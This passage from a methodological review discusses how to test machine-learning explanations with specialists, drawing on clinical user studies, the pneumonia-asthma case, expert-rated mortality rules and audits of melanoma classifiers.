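| Background, criteria and reasoning | 24% | Better for 1 expert, worse for 7, unchanged for 1 |

More detailed accounts of the experts' standards mostly made the imitation worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that part of expert judgment is hard to express, and that the experts may have rationalised their scores, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. This would fit Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people report the causes of their judgments poorly. But the editing technique may be part of the problem. Its developers designed it to change facts in a model, and it may work poorly with long descriptions of someone's taste. The study used only one small model, and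 judging a business idea is more subjective than diagnosing sepsis.

The experts were not entirely consistent either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, so the exact rate means little. Still, we can't expect an automatic score to match an expert's scores more closely than the expert's own rescoring does.

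Anyone who turns interviews into criteria should therefore test the criteria on new explanations. The specialists can rate these explanations without seeing the automatic scores, then rate some of them again a few weeks later. If the automatic scores agree with the specialists' ratings about as well as the specialists agree with their own earlier ratings, the criteria reflect the specialists' standards.

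### What to disclose and how to word the conclusion

A report of an interview study should give its readers:

- the claim under test and the result that would have counted against it
- who the specialists were, how the researchers recruited them, how many declined, and any ties to the developers
- how many explanations each person saw, how the researchers chose them, whether anyone screened them for plausibility, and how many went with wrong predictions
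- what the specialists knew when they answered, including whether they had given their own judgment first and whether there were decoys
- the questions and the codebook
- who coded the answers, how much of the material two people coded, and the alpha for each important code before any discussion
- the number of *people* who approved, objected, misread the explanation or did not comment, along with the cases that contradict the main finding
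- the results of any faithfulness tests, or a plain statement that nobody ran one

The conclusion should then claim no more than the evidence supports. The sentences below are invented, but the results in them come from the studies above.

| Result | Justified | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 participants ranked SHAP first | "Most of the 15 clinicians preferred the SHAP bar chart for the one patient we showed them. We did not test whether it describes the model." | "Clinicians validated SHAP as the best explanation method." |
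| 6 of 15 misread the counterfactuals | "Six of 15 clinicians took the scenarios for a time series, so the table needs a new design and another test." | "Clinicians understood the counterfactuals after a short introduction." |
| Five clinicians gave an average of 4.60 for plausibility | "Five clinicians at one institution found the main factors medically plausible. Some of these factors overlap with the definition of remission." | "Experts confirmed that the model's reasoning is sound." |
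| An automatic score of 0.89 | "The explanations mostly cited evidence that specialists consider relevant, but 81% of the answers were wrong." | "The model reasons like an expert." |

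## Measuring whether explanations improve specialists' decisions

Most participants in the cardiology interviews by Haas and colleagues called the rule useful, but none made a decision that anyone could mark as right or wrong. To check this impression, researchers have to measure how well specialists decide with and without the explanation.

Specialists can prefer the explanations that help them less. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI's suggested findings on 80 chest X-rays each. Participants saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the X-rays, and also saw a heat map, a written explanation or both for the rest. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heat maps last, below having no explanation. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although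 both were right 70% of the time.

Across all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with the written explanations than with the heat maps, which they disliked. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. When a wrong suggestion came with a fairly accurate written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.

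### The staged experiment

The basic experiment takes each specialist through a case in three stages. For the invented heart-failure patient, they might be:

1. The cardiologist reads the record and decides alone whether to admit the patient.
2. She sees the predicted risk of 45% and decides again.
3. She sees the SHAP chart next to the prediction and decides once more.

The effect of the prediction is how much a specialist's decision changes after she sees it, and any further change after she sees the chart explaining it is the effect of the explanation. A study that shows both at once can't separate the two effects. In the neurosurgeon study by Jin and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came from the model's grade, before the doctors had seen a heat map.

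In this sequence, specialists may improve just because they look at the case again, or they may stick to an answer they have already given twice. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning specialists to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with its explanation, but they then need more participants, because some people are better at the task than others. A sensible compromise is to have everyone decide alone first, which measures their skill, and then show everyone the prediction and a random half the explanation too. Any benefit from a second look is then about the same in both groups.

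As in an interview study, researchers should add extra cases that the model got wrong. They shouldn't tell participants how many.

### What to measure

Overall accuracy can hide how an explanation affects specialists' decisions. In this invented example, specialists choose between two diagnoses in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80.

| | Right answers when the model is right (80 cases) | Right answers when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Overall accuracy |
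|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 14 | 74% |
| With the prediction | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| With the prediction and explanation | 74 | 6 | 80% |

The explanation changed at least eight of the specialists' answers but did not change their overall accuracy. Before seeing it, they disagreed with the model in ten cases where the model was right and ten where it was wrong. After seeing it, they switched to the model's answer in four cases of each kind. The explanation was as persuasive when the model was wrong as when it was right, so it did not help the specialists tell good predictions from bad ones.

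Researchers should count changes from a wrong answer to a right one separately from changes from right to wrong. They should report the first as a share of the initially wrong answers and the second as a share of the initially right ones. If specialists got 90% of the answers right at first, only the other 10% can be corrected, however good the explanation is.

Specialists' confidence in their wrong answers also matters. A doctor who is certain of a wrong diagnosis will probably start treatment, while a doubtful one may order another test. An explanation could therefore be valuable without changing any diagnoses if it made specialists less sure of their wrong answers. Researchers measure this by asking for a confidence rating with every decision and comparing the ratings for right and wrong answers. They should also record the time taken. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants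 spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with both kinds.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues published the reference experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

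| | Accuracy | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Regulators had recommended explanations partly as a protection against model errors, and the last two rows test that idea. Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, and explanations recovered 2.3 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). This doesn't prove that explanations are useless against bias, since they may have recovered as much as seven points or lost almost three more. But even at the favourable end, clinicians with the biased model and its explanations would have done worse than clinicians with no model.

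The figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a model gained 2.9 points on ordinary patients and lost 11.3 on those affected by its bias, clinicians would be better off without it once the bias affected more than about one patient in five.

With 457 clinicians, the interval extended about five points either side of the estimate. To distinguish a true effect of 2.3 points from zero, it would have to be less than half as wide, which would require more than four times as many clinicians, or over 2,000. A trial with 30 specialists can detect only very large effects, so the explanation may have helped or harmed their decisions even if the trial finds no significant difference.

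### Thirty-one geneticists

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) used the compromise design with medical geneticists, who often recognise rare syndromes from a patient's face. Participants looked at 18 photographs, mostly chose between five syndromes and "unaffected" with no help, and then chose again after seeing the model's probabilities. Eighteen participants saw only the probabilities. The other 13 also saw a heat map of the face and a chart that added up the map's values for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers had picked 12 photographs that the model classified correctly and six that it misclassified.

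An answer scored +1 if it changed from wrong to right, −1 if it changed from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score is therefore the net change in accuracy, shown here in percentage points. Participants rated their confidence on a five-step scale from −2 to +2.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy, model wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
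| Confidence, model right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, model wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong predictions made the geneticists lose about one right answer in five, and the explanations did almost nothing to prevent it. The drop in confidence was larger with explanations, but only by a tenth of a step on the scale, and the ratings varied widely. Sümer and colleagues still see the difference as a sign that the explanations made people more critical, which would be useful because a doubtful geneticist can order a genetic test.

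One wrong prediction in three is far more than most hospitals would accept, so the overall averages from such a study don't carry over to practice. For a model that is right in a share *p* of cases, the expected effect is:

effect = *p* × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss when it is wrong)

When two thirds of the predictions are right, the prediction alone adds 5.6 points. If 95% were right, the same gains from right predictions and losses from wrong ones would add 17.0 points, or 12.8 if explanations were shown too. This assumes people react to each prediction the same way whatever the model's record, but they probably trust a model more once they know it is usually right.

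The geneticists' opinions were a poor guide to these results. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the usefulness of the predictions at 0.54 on average, the heat maps at −0.44 and the charts at −0.55. Their ratings of the maps and charts were highly correlated (0.93), and in written comments they used the two names interchangeably. The two may have been equally unhelpful, since the charts only summarised the maps, or the geneticists may have formed one opinion of "the explanations" and entered it twice. Either way, a developer could not have used the ratings to choose between them. The ratings also correlated only weakly with whether the answer improved (0.15 for the maps and 0.17 for the charts).

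### Experience and the order of advice

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience protects people from bad advice. In one experiment, 623 lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. In another, 153 primary care physicians looked at images of many skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses. Participants saw the AI's prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

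GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations, but a different model had made the predictions. GPT-4V was therefore justifying another model's answers without access to that model's reasoning.

Lay people gained 13.4 points from written explanations when the prediction was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, they gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. The predictions were right for ten of the 12 images, so written explanations gave the largest average improvement. By the formula above, written explanations would beat the prediction alone for any model that is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average would choose written explanations, even though they caused the largest losses when the model was wrong.

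Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weak because the task was very hard. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of images, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong predictions to change. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with AI, which means they often followed it. Some may have followed it just as readily when it was wrong, but replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not have lowered their accuracy.

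Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task avoids the difference in difficulty. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every image that the AI got wrong, and found more of them among the students. But this label partly measures skill. Each physician saw at least two such images. Someone who saw two, ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each correctly would still be labeled deferential 78% of the time. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the most deferential users were the worst performers without AI. That may be true, but the definition would produce some of this pattern by itself. Counting how often people switched to the AI's particular wrong diagnosis would be a better measure.

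The physicians improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points), though the difference was not significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). An explanation can apparently help doctors judge how far to trust their own answers even if it doesn't improve the answers.

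The experiments also varied the order of advice and decision. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw it from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders. The share of deferential participants tended to be higher when the advice came first. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who received written explanations. However, that increase amounts to three or four people, because the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each.

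Asking specialists to decide before seeing the advice is good practice, but the data don't support the claim that the order mattered almost as much as who was judging the advice. That claim appears in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

### Reported and measured benefits

Ud Din and colleagues' review covers 51 imaging studies. When clinicians were asked whether explanations were useful, the studies almost always reported a positive answer, but decisions did not improve as consistently. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found harm.

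Even 23 is probably too high a count of explanations that worked, because some studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. The review lists the neurosurgeon study as positive for this reason, although its heat maps made no significant difference.

The gap between opinion and performance was widest for attribution methods, such as heat maps and SHAP values.

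| Explanation | Studies | Reported benefit | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 37 | 97 clinicians in a survey found heat maps clear and trustworthy | 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses in real use, and 28 clinicians did worse as explanations of breast images became more detailed |
| Examples, such as similar cases and counterfactuals | 11 | 118 people trusted counterfactuals more than two attribution methods | 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% with similar cases |
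| Concepts, such as named anatomical landmarks | 6 | 46 clinicians found explanations of ultrasound images useful in about three quarters of cases | Seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately |

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and concepts look more promising than attribution. They suggest that doctors have to think about the alternatives when they compare similar cases, but only glance at a heat map. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 118 people in the largest study of examples were not experts, and the outcomes that favored counterfactuals included trust and satisfaction, which are opinions. The measured improvements come from groups of 16 and seven, which are too small for a low risk-of-bias rating under the review's rules.

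Only eight studies in the review received a low risk rating, while 13 were rated moderate and 31 high. These add up to 52, so at least one count is slightly off. The review also misreports one of the low-risk studies, saying that the 31 geneticists had a favourable view of the heat maps when their average rating was negative.

Attribution methods may work better when combined with text. *Fool Me Once?* found that heat maps and text together helped most when correct predictions came with accurate explanations and wrong predictions came with poor ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that marks regions of the image and describes them in words. It raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with ordinary AI. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis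 accuracy*, later reported an improvement in accuracy as well, so explanations can sometimes help experts.

### Sleep scorers and the choice of standard

How meaningful an accuracy score is depends on the standard used to calculate it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who look for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity. Each scored about 12 hours of recordings, some by hand and others with an AI. The AI either just marked the events or also showed its confidence and the signals behind each mark. The professionals used it either from the start or as a check after they had finished scoring.

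When scorers used the transparent version as a later check, it improved detection of individual events by about 30% compared with the version that only marked them. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes. Most preferred to have help from the start, which was faster but did not give the best results.

The main standard was the set of clinical labels that had trained the AI. Sleep scorers at different institutions often disagree about what counts as an arousal. If the clinic that made the labels counted borderline events and a participant's own clinic did not, the participant could raise her score by accepting the AI's marks, without becoming any better at recognising arousals. Kraft and colleagues use a measure that makes this easy to see:

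benefit ratio = (score with AI − score alone) ÷ (AI's score − score alone)

In an invented example, a person scores 0.50 alone and 0.65 with the AI's help, and the AI scores 0.70. The ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75, so the person's score has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that, with these labels, the ratio measures how far someone has adopted the AI's agreement with its training standard. As a secondary check, they compared the results with a consensus of human scorers.

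A safer standard is a later test result or the judgment of a separate panel that has never seen the AI's output. The transparent version also combined explanations with confidence scores, so finding out which of them helped would require another condition with the scores alone.

### Nurse schedulers and eye tracking

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured where participants looked and what they decided. The 16 participants, mostly ward managers, reviewed suggestions for changing a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. They saw six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without a reason.

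Of the 49 remarks about explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly differed. Eye tracking showed, however, that with reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

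Rollwagen and colleagues infer that planners used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking the plan. This would be worrying, because planners can discover a bad suggestion only by looking at the plan. A simpler possibility is that reading the extra text takes time, which lowers the share of time spent on the plan. The results can't distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers counted accepted suggestions without scoring whether accepting them was right. They could settle the question by adding a few suggestions that would leave a night shift short of staff. If planners accepted more of these when a reason was attached, it would show that the reasons had replaced checking.

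### Learning from a model

Explanations might also teach specialists something they can use later without the model. The staged experiment doesn't measure this, because the model's answer is on the screen when the specialist makes the final decision. To test for learning, researchers need to have specialists decide new cases without AI.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran such a test with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, looking for ones that were new to people and teachable. They then found positions in which each concept mattered. The pupils were four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article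 on the chess site Lichess.

The four grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first set. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16, or about 6%. The result is encouraging, particularly because players this strong have little left to learn, but it wouldn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if the design were perfect.

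The design also had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle, or because the final set was easier. Giving half the players the two sets in reverse order would have controlled for difficulty. To control for practice, the researchers could have included final puzzles on concepts they had not taught. If players had improved as much on these, the lessons about particular concepts would have made no difference.

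Even with these controls, the experiment would show only that players can learn from AlphaZero's moves. It would not show that they have learned the concept as the program represents it, because a grandmaster might infer a different rule from the solutions, one that happens to work on the new puzzles. This difference matters to someone who wants to validate an account of AlphaZero's reasoning, though it hardly matters to a chess coach.

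In a medical version, radiologists could read 20 films alone, study another 20 with the model's explanations, and read 20 new ones alone a week later. A second group would study the same films with only the correct diagnoses. If the first group improved more, the explanations would have taught them something beyond the diagnoses. Such studies could also show whether doctors lose skills by relying on a model. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that had followed clinicians for long enough to find out.

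### Interviews after the experiment

An experiment can record that a specialist changed her diagnosis after seeing a heat map, but the researchers may have to ask her why. The answers can change how a result should be interpreted. In the nurse-scheduling study, three participants had never noticed the explanations, so the unchanged acceptance rate partly reflects the screen's layout. More visible explanations might have had more influence, for better or worse. Two geneticists said they didn't know how to use the explanations, even after a tutorial.

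Interviews are most useful when researchers ask about particular decisions. One photograph in the geneticists' study showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the model gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition. The heat map highlighted the eyebrows, which can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome, so it could have alerted people to the error. An expert on the research team suggested that many clinicians might not know this sign. The researchers could have tested this by asking the participants who switched to the wrong answer what they made of the eyebrows.

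The researchers should hold these interviews after the last case, so that the questions don't affect later decisions, but on the same day if possible. They can ask about the participant's harmful changes of mind and about cases where she rejected a wrong prediction that others accepted. They should show her each case again without saying at first which answer was correct, because someone who knows she was wrong will look for an excuse.

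Researchers can also use the record of each stage to identify mistaken accounts. If a doctor says that the heat map convinced her, but she had already changed her diagnosis after seeing the prediction and before seeing the map, the map can't have been the cause. Even if the record fits her account, the account may be only a plausible story of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described, and a further experiment can test it. If several doctors say that a highlighted border convinced them, the researchers can remove that highlighting in some new cases and see whether fewer doctors change their minds.

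## What to do when specialists reject an explanation

A specialist who rejects an explanation usually can't tell what caused the disagreement. Suppose the chart for the invented heart-failure patient shows −6 points for diabetes, and the cardiologist objects that diabetes makes heart failure worse. The disagreement has four possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | In this example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
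|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist misread the explanation | The label says "diabetes = 0", so the −6 is for *not* having diabetes | Ask her to restate the explanation | Her restatement is wrong, and she drops the objection once someone corrects it |
| The explanation misdescribes the model | The method credited diabetes with the effect of a drug that many diabetic patients take | Change diabetes in the records and rerun the model, then compare explanation methods | The predicted risk hardly moves, or other methods don't list diabetes |
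| The model learned something false | The diabetic patients in the training data came from a clinic with unusually close follow-up | Collect data on patients without that follow-up | The pattern disappears |
| The specialist's knowledge is wrong or incomplete | Diabetic patients with heart failure really do deteriorate less often, for a reason nobody has found yet | Collect the same data | The pattern holds |

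It makes sense to restate the explanation first, then rerun the model, and collect new data last. Restating takes a minute and rerunning doesn't take much longer, but collecting new data can take months. New data also won't help if the model never used the disputed pattern.

A specialist can restate an explanation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the example of a loan model in which age looks important only because the model uses it to adjust for age-related effects in other inputs. A banker who takes "important" to mean that age itself predicts default will reject an accurate chart. The interviewer should therefore ask the specialist not only to restate the explanation but also to say what she thinks follows from it.

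Researchers should change an input in many records, because its effect may depend on the patient's other values. To test a language model's written reasons, they change the case it is given. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses such changes to catch explanations that name a factor with no influence or omit one that matters. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 justified its choice by saying that staying on course is generally preferred over swerving, but it broke that principle in a related case.

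Comparing explanation methods is most useful when a feature, such as skin texture in a photograph, can't be changed without changing others. Lago and colleagues tried two heat-map methods on one breast lesion detector, and Ablation CAM matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM. A radiologist who rejected an Eigen CAM map might therefore have no objection to the detector itself. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two methods can share a flaw.

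### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A well-known rejected explanation comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models consisted of readable rules, and one of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

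Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, nobody needed medical training to question the rule, but the doctors worked out why it was probably true of the data. They added that people with asthma may watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

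Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care, but 20% would die if they stayed at home. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk for these patients. If the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, the asthma patients will go home and their risk of death will rise to 20%.

The explanation was faithful, because the model consisted of rules and nobody had misread the one about asthma. The same pattern appeared in a logistic regression in the 1990s and in the model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 on 9,847 patients. More data from any hospital that also sent asthma patients to intensive care would have shown the same low death rate, and a careless reader of the table above would have concluded that the doctors were wrong about asthma.

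So the new data have to come from somewhere the suspected reason is absent. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a similar case. Networks that read medical images relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. The explanations faithfully showed this reliance, just as they showed reliance on cloudy patches in the lung, but they didn't show which of the two was spurious. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The paper argues that researchers can expose a false pattern by intervening or by finding a population where it is known to break, but that both require knowledge of the subject, which the explanation can't supply.

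The ideal data would come from patients with asthma who stayed at home, but no ethical doctor would keep them there to collect it. Caruana and colleagues make the same point about randomising care in general. The doctors' account of how hospitals treat asthma was therefore the best evidence available, and it was more useful than their disapproval of the rule.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided they were too risky to use on patients. The team knew how to correct the asthma problem but worried that the networks had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see, for example that pregnancy lowers the risk. The readable 2015 model revealed two more suspect patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues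 wanted to investigate before changing either pattern. Looking for similar cases is a good habit after any justified objection.

### Repairing the model

Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician edited the same model to give asthma patients an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because these patients' true risk may be above average.

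Lasko, Strobl and Stead object to such patches in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023). In their view, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent the patient home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients, and the asthma case showed that this assumption was wrong. Changing one number in the model leaves every other prediction dependent on the same assumption.

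The objection is convincing, though an edit at least removes a known danger. An alternative from *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) is to add the missing information about treatment and retrain the model. But *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that including such a variable may not be enough. In this case, treatment comes after the decision the model is meant to inform, so a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient can't enter it as a fact. The team would have to estimate the risk under each option, which is harder and needs different data.

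The asthma case does not fit neatly into the four categories, because the model's pattern was true of the records but wrong as a guide to admission. Before deciding whether the model or the specialist is right, researchers should write down exactly what the model predicts and what question the specialist has in mind.

### Using disagreement to find faults

In the asthma case, someone noticed a strange rule by chance. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues searched for such rules systematically in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019). They trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, using 24,508 intensive-care admissions to one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The model used 126 rules, each describing a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low score for responsiveness.

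Each rule defined a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians rated how much belonging to each group raised or lowered the risk of death, without seeing how many of its members had died. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, and investigated the rules whose two ranks differed most.

One gap involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The clinicians expected patients with very low scores to die more often than they did. The database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, because nobody could assess them. Of these patients, 19% died, compared with 28% of patients without a tube who scored below 8. The clinicians were right about unresponsive patients, but many patients with very low scores weren't known to be unresponsive.

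Another gap involved the oxygen ratio, a measure of how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. Patients with a high ratio should do well, yet they died more often than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the average. About 60% of patients with a measurement had a breathing tube, but only 6% of those without a measurement did, so a ratio different from the average was a clue that the patient had a tube. Among patients with a high ratio, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

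The oxygen ratio was also the most important input for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings. A chart ranking the inputs would have shown the same one at the top in both cases, and the clinicians would probably have approved it. The fault emerged because they had to say *how* the ratio affected risk before they saw the answer.

Sometimes the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They underrated two abnormal blood tests that earlier research had linked to death, and overrated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition. Gennatas and colleagues suggest that clinicians' knowledge of the effect of age may need to be re-examined. However, the data may be misleading here, as in the asthma example. If doctors admit only the fitter patients over 80 to intensive care, the low death rate among those patients can't guide decisions about whom to admit.

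The team then removed the rules that clinicians disagreed with most and tested what remained:

| Test data | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
|---|---|
| Other patients from the same database | Worse |
| The same patients, after the database's maintainers had recoded it | Better |
| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | Better |

The reduced model also needed only about 400 training patients to reach its best performance on the later database, while the full model needed about 800. But when the team kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, performance fell again. Some disputed rules evidently contained useful information, as one would expect if clinicians are sometimes mistaken.

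These results are limited because all the patients came from one hospital, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the model on the later version of the data. Removing disputed rules also means assuming that the model is wrong in every disagreement. It may be better to use the method to give researchers a short list of places to look for errors in the data, which needed no retraining.

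### Dermatologists as describers

Gennatas and colleagues could express their model as rules, but an image classifier has no rules to show specialists. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023 preprint) describes how specialists helped audit five classifiers that try to tell melanoma from harmless lesions, two of which were smartphone apps. For each classifier, a second model learned to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The team discarded pairs that didn't get the intended ratings.

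In a randomised, blinded study, two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of pairs of images. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma, then listed any differences between the two in their own words. This makes them less likely to simply agree with an explanation, because they aren't given one to approve. They describe how the two images differ, and the way the images were made connects those differences to the classifier.

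The most common difference for every classifier was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. The researchers checked the finding about pinkness by digitally shifting the colour of 20,260 images and rerunning the classifiers. Pinker images made one classifier's ratings more benign and another's more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. Differences in pinkness between photos probably come from lighting or camera settings, so a different phone could alter the diagnosis. The researchers could not check most other features this way, because no existing technique could reliably change, say, only the pattern of pigment.

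Not every odd feature was clearly a fault. Brown spots on the surrounding skin appear in no diagnostic guideline, but they can indicate age and sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. Hair may show where on the body the lesion is. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier may have linked hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin. In the preprint, hair typically pushed predictions for magnified images towards benign and sometimes pushed those for ordinary photographs towards malignant. Because the direction changed with the type of camera, the effect looks more like a coincidence in the data than a real property of skin.

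The dermatologists agreed most often with the Scanoma app's classifier about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. A buyer who chose by agreement would not have picked the most accurate one.

The method can find only what dermatologists can notice and name, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss patterns peculiar to AI. It also couldn't separate the effect of darker skin from that of darker lighting. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the search. It maps which concepts inside an image model depend on each other, and uses the map to pick out features that the model relies on even though they rarely accompany the object in an unbiased setting. Its examples include freight cars and hummingbirds. A dermatologist would still be needed to judge the features picked out for melanoma, whereas almost anyone can judge what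 normally surrounds a hummingbird.

### Findings that nobody can check from memory

Researchers often use models to study questions nobody has answered, so specialists have no known answer to compare an explanation with. If agreement with specialists is still the standard, a method scores well for rediscovering textbook facts, and a true discovery counts as an error.

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with an experiment instead of relying on specialists' agreement. Their method, GCT, was one of the four that Sanchez and Yu graded. Antonello's team wanted to know which kinds of language activate particular parts of the brain, down to a single voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan.

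1. Three people listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner. For each voxel, the team trained a model to predict its activity from the words.
2. The team ran the model on a large catalogue of phrases of up to three words. A language model summarised the phrases with the highest predicted activity as a short explanation, such as "food preparation".
3. The language model wrote sentences that fitted the explanation, and the researchers checked that these raised the *predicted* activity.
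4. The language model wrote new stories, with each paragraph devoted to one explanation. The same people read the stories in the scanner, and the researchers measured the *actual* activity.

The third step tests whether the explanation describes the model, and the fourth tests whether it describes the brain. Sanchez and Yu point out that a language model may oversimplify or invent something when it summarises, which is a weakness in the link to the model. The check with new sentences reduces that risk, although a vague summary could still pass.

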